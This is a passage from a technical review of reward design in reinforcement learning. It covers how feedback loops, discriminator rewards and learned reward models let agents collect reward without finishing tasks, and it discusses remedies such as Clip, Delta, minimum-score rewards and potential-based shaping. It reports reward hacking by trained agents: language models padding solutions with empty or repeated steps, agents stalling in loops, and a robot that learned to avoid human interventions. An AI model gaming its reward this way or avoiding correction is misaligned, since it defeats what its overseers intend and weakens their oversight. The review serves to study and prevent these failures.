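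*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog was supposed to walk up a path to a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 separate moves and responded to each on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up each person's responses along a six-step loop in which the dog follows the path almost to the door, cuts back through the garden and starts again. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20.

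Most people assumed that dogs take the future into account. About nine in ten said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, which is roughly what the loop offers. The form of the feedback made little difference. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, repeated the test with one scale of physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and another of praise and scolding. Positive loops appeared for 36 of 40 people on the first scale and 35 of 40 on the second.

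The 2015 paper compares two kinds of learner. One adds up future feedback, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The other takes, in each state, whichever action has received the best feedback there. The 2019 paper turns the second into a learner that infers which policy the teacher has in mind:

P(policy | history) ∝ P(policy) × the product of P(feedback | state, action, policy) over all steps so far

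A policy becomes more probable when the feedback matches what a teacher of that policy would have given. Praise for the first step of the path is evidence that this step is correct. Repeating the loop for the same praise brings the learner no benefit, so a loop with net positive feedback does no harm.

Not all of the data fit this account. In the first experiment, 17 of the 39 people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as expected. Another 17 rewarded almost any step on the path, even one away from the house. That second pattern would mislead a learner that adds up rewards, because the learner could keep collecting reward by walking up and down the path. The same pattern also gives the simpler of the other learners little reason to prefer forwards to backwards.

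People also reduce their rewards as the learner improves. When 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, 24 of them still gave the loop a positive total reward on the last day. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it took the loop. The loop's average total reward was then no longer clearly above zero, although people still praised individual correct steps.

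MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, suggest that this tapering occurs because people judge an action against what the learner usually does. They showed participants a dog that had performed badly, fairly well or well in two earlier episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the same mediocre route. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback on its first step averaged +9.8 if the dog had previously performed badly, −18.3 if fairly well and −10.8 if well. Fatigue cannot easily explain why people praised an action in one case and punished the same action in another, and no fixed table of rewards for states and actions could reproduce these responses.

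Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of action a in state s is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes a in s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from s onward. If an agent always follows the same loop, each step has an advantage of 0 because it is what the policy would do anyway. A trainer whose feedback matches the advantage therefore cannot create a positive circuit for the agent's current behaviour. The agent never plans to collect future feedback, but positive feedback makes its recent actions more probable and negative feedback makes them less probable, so a trainer who keeps praising the steps of a loop will still strengthen it.

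MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, to a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer rewarded the robot many times for staying still near a ball, then later rewarded it once for the same thing. That single reward lowered TAMER's estimate for staying, and the robot drove off. The comparison is suggestive at best because the only trainer was one of the researchers. COACH is also proven to converge only to a local optimum, and only if the feedback matches the advantage or a similar quantity.

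The two diagnoses lead to different advice. Knox and Stone still treat feedback as a reward, but either use a low discount factor or make the task continue. They recommend the low discount factor for practical use because the problem with local updates remains unsolved. Ho, MacGlashan and their colleagues would change how the agent interprets feedback, so that it never adds up praise. The proposals coincide in the simplest case, where a learner that takes the action with the best feedback in each state behaves exactly like one with a discount factor of 0.

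Whether a score is a comment on a single step or a reward to be added up matters once the designer wants an agent that plans ahead. Knox and Stone's continuing task allows such planning. Knox later advised against any discounting in the definition of tasks that end, arguing that people do not judge outcomes that way. Without discounting, a task that ends needs a reward with no positive circuits, meaning loops that earn more reward than they lose. Training on a partly learned reward adds up the model's scores. If those scores come from people who were commenting on single steps, Ho and colleagues' results give a reason to expect positive circuits even when the model predicts those people's scores perfectly.

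### Rewards that favour longer or shorter episodes

The same problem arises without human feedback during training. In adversarial imitation learning, the reward is calculated from a discriminator's output D, as in the humanoid robot's style reward. That reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another common formula, log(D), is never positive. Both are higher when behaviour looks more like the expert's demonstrations, but they have opposite effects on episode length.

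Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show the effect of the positive version in a world with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can also go back from state 2 to state 1, which the expert never does, so a well-trained discriminator gives that step a reward close to 0. If a is the reward for moving from 1 to 2 and b is the reward for reaching the goal, the two routes return:

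- straight to the goal: a + γb
- one trip back first: a + 0 + γ²a + γ³b

The expert's direct route is better than the detour only if a is less than b(1 − γ²)/γ. At a discount factor of 0.99, a must be below about 2% of b. Kostrikov and colleagues calculate that the discriminator would give about 0.3 for a and 0.48 for b, so the detour returns about 1.06 and the direct route only 0.77. The discriminator correctly gives the backward step almost nothing, but taking that step lets the agent earn a, the reward for the forward step, twice.

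In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With the positive reward and no further correction, the agent completely failed to imitate the expert, even with 600 human demonstrations.

The same bias helps in other tasks. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should keep going for as long as it can. The researchers replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always returned 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward has captured anything about the expert.

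The negative version, log(D), gives a negative reward at every step, so the agent gains by ending the episode early. That suits tasks where the agent should reach a goal quickly, but not tasks where a robot should stay upright. A third formula, log(D) − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. But early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

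### Giving the end of an episode a value

Kostrikov and colleagues trace all of these biases to one assumption, that the terminal state is worth 0. Zero is a poor outcome when every other step pays and a good one when every other step costs. Their method learns a reward for the terminal state as well. It extends each finished episode, whether the expert's or the agent's, with a special state that leads only to itself. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator learns from it as from any other. The return from the last action becomes

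r(last state, last action) + γ × r(terminal state)/(1 − γ)

The second term is the value of having finished. If experts finish and the agent does not, the terminal state is typical of experts, so the discriminator gives it a high reward. If the agent falls over where experts stay upright, the terminal state is typical of the agent, so it gets a low reward. In practice, training was more stable when the algorithm learned this value step by step than when it used the formula directly.

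In the two-cell world with a discount factor of 0.9, a terminal reward of 0.2 per step would make finishing worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.2/0.1 = 2.8, compared with 2 for looping. Any terminal reward above about 0.11 would make finishing worth more than looping. Knox and Stone's continuing task works similarly, because reaching the goal is worth whatever the agent can expect to earn from a new start.

On the robot arm, the agent with the corrected reward quickly learned from the same kind of demonstrations. However, *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the correction turns a task of limited length into an endless one, and that the designer has to modify each environment to add the extra states.

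*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) proposes replacing purely positive and purely negative reward functions with neutral ones. The paper argues that an agent may loop to collect more reward even with an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward to the expert's action and 0 to every other action.

The problem persists in larger models. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) warns that robots trained on positive learned rewards have an incentive to "stay alive" and never complete a manipulation task that ends on success. Its fix is to cap the learned reward and then subtract the cap, so that every step has a negative reward. This works when success is the only way to end the episode. If the robot can also end it by dropping the object, the subtraction makes dropping it more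 attractive.

Removing all positive rewards does not always prevent stalling either. In *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024), an agent searching for a good design gets a reward of −1 each time it calls a computationally intensive simulator and 0 for every other step. An agent that never calls the simulator and never finishes therefore gets 0, the highest possible return. The designers allowed at most L calls and added a penalty to every episode that ended without reaching its target. After l calls, the penalty is −(L − l) − 1, which brings the total return to −L − 1. A successful episode returns at least −L, so any success now returns more than any failure.

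When most endings are failures, designers may want the bias towards longer episodes. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) trains a two-legged robot and ends an episode when the robot's head or torso touches the ground. The designers added a survival reward to keep the robot from trying to end episodes this way early in training.

Ending an episode can also act as an unintended penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can stop a robot when it is about to go wrong. The researchers set the added reward for these interventions to zero, but the robot still learned to avoid them above all else because a stopped robot could collect no further reward. Its success rate collapsed. The researchers solved this by treating the stop as a truncation, which means the episode still ends, but the algorithm includes the estimated value of the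 next state, as if the task had gone on. Time limits can be treated the same way, since they also interrupt a task without completing it.

A larger reward for finishing also carries a risk if the agent decides when it has finished. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model draws an image, revises it over several rounds and can declare it done at any point. At first the model lost 0.5 for a wrong declaration and got no bonus for a correct one, so stopping broke even only if the model was certain. The researchers then added a bonus for correct declarations and a penalty for editing an image that was already right, so stopping broke even at 50% confidence. Final accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and 112 of the 116 remaining failures were images the model had wrongly declared done.

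## Loops that exploit the mistakes of a trained reward model

One overrated step can make looping earn a higher return than finishing if the agent can repeat it. Suppose that in the two-cell world the model correctly gives 0 for staying in A and for moving back from B, and its only mistake is to give 0.2 for moving from A to B. An agent that goes back and forth collects 0.2 on every second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 0.2/(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.05, which is slightly more than the 1 it would get for finishing at once.

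The same mistake would do no harm on the finishing action. The return for finishing would rise from 1 to 1.2, and the agent would finish anyway. In general, an error e that the agent can collect only once changes its return by at most e. If the error lies on one step of a loop with p steps, repeating the loop forever turns it into

e/(1 − γᵖ)

With γ = 0.99 and a two-step loop, the discounted total is about 50 times the original error. Without discounting, repeating a loop of p steps for an episode of T steps multiplies the error by about T/p, so a longer time limit increases the return from the same mistake. The gain depends on the total error around the loop, because errors of opposite sign can cancel. If the model in the example also gave −0.2 for the way back, going back and forth would return only about 0.1.

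An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss such a mistake because it averages over a fixed set of examples, and the overrated step may be one example in a thousand. Once the agent loops, every second step it takes is the overrated one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general point that good predictions on the training data do not guarantee good behaviour on the responses that the optimised policy produces, and lists repetitive text among the symptoms.

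### Agents trained on frozen reward models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example from the table-tennis video game Pong. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons between clips one or two seconds long, while the agent trained on the model's current predictions. Normally, new clips kept coming from the agent's latest behaviour, but in one test the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that kept repeating the same sequence of events.

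The comparisons in this test came from a program that knew the true score, so careless labelling cannot explain this. According to the researchers, the agent's behaviour changed during training, so a model fitted to early clips captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins very few, so the early clips probably contained far more evidence about losing. If the learned reward is negative for losing a point and zero for winning one, an endless rally is the best policy even when the rally itself earns nothing. In that case the model's mistake is that it failed to learn the reward for winning points, and the loop is not a positive circuit.

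In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested frozen reward models. They first trained agents on nine Atari games, updating the reward model throughout. Then they took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the runs that Ibarz and colleagues plotted for these three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

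These reward models' predictions generally matched the true score well when summed over 1,000 steps. They matched it less precisely over 25 steps, and the researchers suggest that agents exploited this imprecise timing. A comparison between two 25-step clips shows which clip is better but not which moment made it better. A model could therefore give part of the reward for jumping towards a key, before the agent touches it. In the original agent's play, the jump would nearly always end with the agent taking the key, so the mistake would hardly show. A new agent could jump, turn back and jump again, collecting that part of the reward each time without ever taking the key.

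### What fresh comparisons can and cannot remove

Updating the reward model during training works against such loops because the more often the agent repeats a loop, the more of the randomly chosen clips show it. Annotators prefer clips with real progress, so the next round of training lowers the loop's score relative to those clips. Once the loop earns less than the alternatives, the agent can earn more by leaving it. Ibarz and colleagues added new comparisons after every 100,000 steps when a program did the labelling, and they saw lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

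*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for language models. The researchers trained generative reward models, which are language models that critique two answers before naming the better one. Part of the training reward depended on how closely the critique matched one written by a person. Human critiques are scarce, so the researchers trained another model, MetaRM, to predict this part of the reward where no human critique existed. When they trained MetaRM only at the start, its accuracy gradually fell as the reward models' critiques changed. Updating it at every training step kept its accuracy high and produced reward models that did better on the benchmarks.

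Updating the reward model with new human comparisons can correct a loop only after the agent has found it. Even with updates, Ibarz and colleagues saw periods in which the score fell while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. Their annotators labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps between sessions. Christiano and colleagues halved the labelling rate each time the number of elapsed steps doubled, so there were fewer new labels to correct a loop that appeared late in training. Ibarz and colleagues' full schedule of 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours to label for each game, at their assumed rate of 750 labels an hour.

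Comparing short clips can also fail to reveal the value of a long loop. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 and a loop scores 0.03 per step. Over a 25-step clip the loop totals 0.75, so the reward model correctly ranks a clip that ends in success above a clip of looping. But with a discount factor of 0.99, looping forever returns 3, more than finishing earns. Training on more comparisons will keep widening the gap between the two clips' scores, since the training loss never quite reaches zero, but it isn't guaranteed to widen the gap enough to make finishing the better choice.

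Loops are harder to fix when the annotators themselves prefer the steps that make them up, because more comparisons from the same people would only confirm those preferences. People in the Atari experiments favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

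### Empty steps in mathematical solutions

A language model that solves a mathematics problem can exploit a reward model in much the same way. Although no state recurs exactly, the language model can add the same kind of step again and again. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, studied what happens when a process reward model scores each of those steps. If cₖ is the score after step k, a solution with K steps has the return

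α(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) + reward for a correct answer − β × drift

The drift term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the main experiments, α was 1, the reward for a correct answer was 5, and β was 0.1.

The scores came from a model trained on automatic labels. For each step of a sample solution, another language model tried eight times to complete the solution from there. The step counted as correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. This label shows whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step helped. An empty step usually doesn't change the chances of success, so it can be labeled correct because of the useful steps before it.

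After reinforcement learning with this reward, the small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct wrote many short steps that contributed nothing. In one printed solution to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, the first five steps are phrases such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", with scores from 0.98 down to 0.93. Later steps consist of the word "Step" followed by an emoji or a word such as "ready" or "nothing", and score between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution has a return of 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1, it must contain well over 100 steps.

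The reward model gave the emptiest steps low scores, which means it partly detected them. But these scores were still positive, and at 0.13 per step, 39 empty steps earn more reward than a correct answer.

To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions. For a problem about dividing 220 baseball cards among brothers, they added nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeated a middle step, or repeated the last sentence. With the plain process reward, the nonsense steps and the repeated middle step both gave far higher returns than the original solution.

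Two common remedies also failed some of these tests. With a length penalty, nonsense steps and repeated middle steps still raised the score substantially. Dividing each solution's total score by its number of steps gives an average, which still rises when the repeated part scores above it. When the last sentence was repeated enough times, the padded solution scored higher than the original under both remedies.

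An outcome reward model scores a solution only once, at the end, so its mistakes cannot add up over steps. On MATH, a set of competition problems, adding such a model to the reward for correct answers left accuracy at 30.57%, against 30.58% without it. The model didn't help, probably because the rule used to reward correct answers already checked them more accurately.

### The Clip and Delta corrections

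Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit what extra steps can earn. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

Clip reward for step k = min(cₖ − η, 0)

Steps above the threshold earn nothing and worse ones cost something, so no number of extra steps can raise the total. The other correction, Delta, pays the difference between each score and the next:

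- for steps before the last two: cₖ − cₖ₊₁
- for the last step but one: its own score
- for the last step: 0, since the reward for a correct answer already covers it

In a four-step solution, the Delta rewards add up to

(c₁ − c₂) + (c₂ − c₃) + c₃ + 0 = c₁

Every score after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes (its middle terms cancel). A hundred more steps would add a hundred more canceling pairs.

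For example, take a three-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. A padded version inserts three empty steps, each with a score of 0.6, before the last step. With a threshold of 0.7 for Clip, the totals from the step scores are:

| Reward | Original solution | Padded solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.65 | 4.45 |
| Clip | 0 | −0.3 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under Delta, the total depends only on the first step's score, but the later scores still affect training because the algorithm credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards. The same cancellation reduces the sum for step k to αcₖ plus the reward for a correct answer. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and the final result, but not for the scores of later steps. The process scores act as if they had a discount factor of 0, the setting that protects TAMER from loops, while the reward for a correct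 answer keeps its full weight.

Neither Delta nor Clip repairs the reward model. Under Delta, an empty step gets the same credit as a useful one if it scores as high. Clip discourages empty steps only if they score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would not penalize the three empty steps in the example.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH when it always picks the most probable next word and when it samples words according to their probabilities.

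| Training reward | Most probable word | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answer + plain process scores, first pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correct answer + both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The result for plain process scores is from the first pass through the training data, and performance fell further after that. Normalising the scores, a standard way to stabilise training, only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.66% after the second pass and 12.36% after the fifth.

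Clip and Delta clearly prevented the damage, but the case for adding a process reward model at all is weaker. Gao and colleagues trained six models with up to 7 billion parameters. With random sampling, models trained with both Clip and Delta scored between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points higher on MATH than models trained with the correct-answer reward alone. When the models always chose the most probable word, five gained less than one point each and the sixth lost 0.4. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored 83.38%, compared with 83.16% with the correct-answer reward alone and 83.30% before this training.

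### Scoring a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the problem to the sum, but replaces the sum with the lowest step score. Developers commonly judge solutions by this score when they use a process reward model to choose among finished ones. The paper's method, PURE, also trains the language model on it. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one has a return equal to that score, and later steps have a return of 0.

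In the example above, the original solution would return 0.8 and the padded one 0.6. An extra step can never raise the minimum, so repeating an overrated step gains nothing, however large the error.

To keep the usual training code, which adds up rewards, Cheng and colleagues give each score a weight that is larger for lower scores:

new reward for step i = cᵢ × exp(−cᵢ/T) / (sum of exp(−cⱼ/T) over all steps j)

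As T approaches 0, all the weight moves to the worst step. At T = 0.1, the paper's setting, the two example solutions have returns of about 0.84 and 0.62. The return only approximates the minimum, so extra high-scoring steps can still raise it a little. But it is a weighted average, so it can never exceed the highest single score.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, runs that summed process scores collapsed at step 25, even when the reward also included checks of final answers. By step 80, their average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, below the 39.5 of the model before training. With the minimum score in place of the sum, training on process scores alone reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from checking answers alone. The runs with process scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

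The collapse under the sum was a stall without literal repetition. The reward model gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that carried it out, so the language model learned to plan without solving. Asked to calculate a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven different headed steps about which identities to apply and never calculated the answer.

The minimum delayed exploitation but did not end it. In the run trained on process scores alone, the share of correct answers dropped sharply at step 270 while the process reward rose. The language model had started to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without any information about whether a solution would follow. All the runs that relied only on process scores eventually ended this way. The minimum may favour such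 replies, since one harmless sentence can have a higher minimum than a long solution with a single doubtful step.

A related failure came from how the algorithm computed the baseline, the typical reward that it subtracts before deciding which responses to make more probable. One version subtracted an average for every step, which penalized longer solutions. The system split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the language model learned to leave out blank lines and write everything as a single step. A different baseline fixed this.

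The most effective addition was a rule-based reward for correct answers on 800 of the 8,000 training problems, which raised the average to 53.3 and kept training stable for longer. But in a run on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the weight of the process scores doubled, training still collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, long and highly repetitive responses had begun to appear among those marked correct. The rule checked only the final answer, so these responses were rewarded despite the repetition.

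Cheng and colleagues tried to detect these responses by measuring how much text each one repeated word for word, and gave them a reward of 0. This hardly helped, because the language model learned to repeat the same content with near-synonyms. The process reward model did not detect the repetition either, because its training data contained no such examples. Cheng and colleagues recommend alternating between training the process reward model and training the language model, the same remedy that worked in the Atari experiments.

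### Repetition in later systems

A model can still learn to repeat itself when the total reward is limited, if repeating a passage makes the whole response look better. Wang and colleagues trained models to write critiques and gave each response at most one bonus, for a critique that matched the human one closely enough. They first measured the match by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made, which led the models to write far too many critiques.

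The researchers then used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's points that match the human's). Late in training, responses became extremely long and the models repeated identical critiques. The process reward rose while the reward for choosing the better answer fell.

Repetition could still raise the reward, possibly because duplicates were counted. Suppose the human made one point and the model makes that point and three others. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.4, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. If the model makes the matching point three times and each copy counts, precision rises to 3/6 and the F1 score to 0.67. Wang and colleagues addressed this by telling the language model that computes the similarity to check for repeated arguments first. This corrects the score itself without adding a separate penalty.

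A share of correct steps has a similar weakness. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found a policy that split simple operations into extra sub-steps, so that a solution grew from 19 steps to 39. One of the rewards they tested is

0.4 × share of steps judged correct + 0.6 × final verdict

If 3 of a solution's 19 steps are wrong, adding 20 trivial steps raises the share of correct steps from 84% (16/19) to 92% (36/39) without correcting any errors. The main result came from a reward given once per solution, based only on the process reward model's final verdict. Training with this reward reached an average accuracy of 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training with a rule that checked answers. This result suggests that a learned reward model can help training when it evaluates every step but gives only one reward per solution.

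In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) saw long, repetitive outputs with two other kinds of process reward model, one that scores each step separately and one that ranks neighbouring steps. With both, the reward rose while accuracy fell. They instead estimate h, the probability that a step contains the first fatal mistake, given that all earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is log(1 − h), which is never positive. Added up over a whole solution, these rewards equal the logarithm of the estimated probability that the solution is correct.

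Under this reward, five steps with a 2% risk each total about −0.10, and 20 such steps total about −0.40. Padding therefore lowers the total unless the model assigns it zero risk. In a reinforcement-learning test, this reward performed about as well as a rule that checked answers. But it depends on good estimates of h, and like other rewards that are never positive, it can favour stopping early.

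Fixed reward rules can produce the same behaviour. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports that a medical language model artificially repeated phrases when part of its reward depended on length. The developers added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences.

Agents that use tools can also keep working without delivering a result. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained on a mix of outcome and process rewards. The process reward encouraged useful habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on earlier work. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. After update 30, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

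The researchers reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent received guidance on individual steps early in training, but after that it could no longer gain reward by prolonging its search. On the first three types of task, it scored an average of 0.568, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained only on outcomes. As with Clip and Delta, the correction mostly removed the harm and left a small advantage over the outcome reward.

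## Paying for progress: level, change and discounting

Rewarding an agent for progress towards its goal can prevent loops, because an agent that returns to where it started has made no overall progress, but this depends on how the designer turns progress into a reward. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles.

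As in Knox's grid example, the agent earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest. If it had lost as much by riding away as it earned by riding closer, it would have earned no net reward from a lap.

Shaping is extra reward that guides an agent towards its goal. A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which kind of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, and traced some well-known failures of shaping to other kinds (*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, 1999).

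### Why the added rewards cancel

The designer first chooses a potential, a number Φ(s) for each state s, such as the estimated progress in that state. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the task reward does not change which policies are best. This holds for any potential, even one that estimates progress very poorly.

The proof adds up the discounted rewards over an episode. For three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the sum is

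[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ cancel. Over T steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the last state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γᵀΦ(s_T) then shrinks to 0 as T grows.

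The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of the state it is already in. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every action in that state by the same amount, so it does not change which action is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. The bicycle reward does not have the required form, and neither does a penalty for barely changing the state, as proved in a later section. For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, so that riding away loses about as much reward as riding closer gains.

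The theorem requires the potential of a terminal state to be 0, so the last step cancels the shaping reward the agent has already collected for its progress. When the potential stands for progress, this can make the reward for finishing look wrong. For example, if an agent finishes from a state with an estimated progress of 0.95 and earns a task reward of 1, the shaping reward for that step is −0.95, and the total for the step is only 0.05. If the designer instead leaves the terminal potential at its estimated value, the agent receives an extra γᵀΦ(s_T), a bonus that depends on the state in which it ends.

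The discount factor in the shaping formula must also match the one the agent uses to compute its return, or the middle terms do not cancel exactly.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain what shaping does if it does not change the best policy. The result applies to algorithms that store an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action and correct it with experience. With potential-based shaping, such a learner makes the same updates as one without shaping whose estimates start from the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, and its accuracy affects the speed of learning but not the task.

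### Three rewards for the same progress estimate

Suppose a learned model estimates progress in the two-cell world. It gives A a progress of 0.3 and the finished task a progress of 1. It also gives B a progress of 0.9, which is badly wrong because the agent can finish only from A. The designer can add one of three rewards to the task reward:

- the level, Φ(s′), which is the progress after the step
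- the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
- the discounted difference, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential of 0 for the finished task

With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns from A are:

| Behaviour | Task reward alone | With level | With plain difference | With discounted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Stay in A for ever | 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Go back and forth for ever | 0 | 6.16 | 0.32 | −0.3 |

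With the level reward, the agent gets a higher return from either way of never finishing than from finishing. Correcting the estimate for B would not solve this, because staying in A would still return 3. A level reward is positive in every state with some progress, so it has the same weakness as a trainer's mostly positive feedback.

The plain difference makes finishing the best choice here, but going back and forth still returns 0.32 rather than 0. Moving to B gains 0.6 and moving back loses 0.6, but the loss comes one step later, so it counts slightly less. In the last column, every return is lower than with the task reward alone by exactly 0.3, which is the progress of A. The model's error about B does not affect the totals.

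### Only differences earn nothing around every loop

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, prove a related theorem about rewards without discounting. They consider any reward F(φ, ψ) that depends only on the progress before a step, φ, and the progress after it, ψ. They call the reward loop-neutral if it adds up to 0 over every sequence of progress values that ends where it began. A reward is loop-neutral if and only if it has the form

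F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ)

for some function h. The simplest choice is h(x) = x, which gives the plain difference.

Rewards of this form cancel around a loop for the reason already given. To prove the other direction, define h(x) as the reward for going from 0 to x, and then apply loop neutrality to three loops:

- Staying at 0 must earn 0, so h(0) = 0.
- Going from 0 to x and back must earn 0, so the way back earns −h(x).
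- Going from 0 to φ, then to ψ, then back to 0 must earn 0, so h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0.

Rearranging the last equation gives the formula. The Delta correction for process reward models uses the same cancellation but subtracts the scores in the opposite order.

Rewarding the change in estimated progress, rather than its level, also limits the effect of errors in the estimate. Suppose each estimate is wrong by at most 0.05 and an episode has 32 steps. The sum of the levels can be wrong by as much as 32 × 0.05 = 1.6. The sum of the changes can be wrong by at most 0.1, because it depends only on the first and last estimates. Returning repeatedly to an overrated state therefore no longer increases the total reward.

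Chen and colleagues tested rewards based on levels and on differences with an agent that answers questions about a series of images. The agent sees one image at a time. When it moves on, the old image and any text its tools extracted from it disappear, so the agent must store what it will need later. Each task consists of subgoals, some of which depend on others. A subgoal counts as verified only when its evidence is valid and every subgoal it depends on is verified.

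A rule-based program measures progress, mainly as the share of subgoals verified, so a learned model's mistakes do not affect the comparison. All three versions below started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and had the same training budget. Strict completion means the agent verified every subgoal, including the final answer.

| Progress reward in training | Strict completion, 500 episodes | Subgoals verified, same episodes | Strict completion, 200 other episodes |
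|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 25.8% | 51.8% | 15.5% |
| None | 23.8% | 54.1% | 12.5% |
| Level | 22.6% | 49.4% | 12.0% |

Rewarding differences in progress led to 16 more completed episodes out of 500 than rewarding levels, a gap of 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6). The level reward also did slightly worse than no progress reward. The evidence that rewarding differences helps is weaker, since it added only ten completed episodes compared with no progress reward, and the version without a progress reward verified more subgoals on average.

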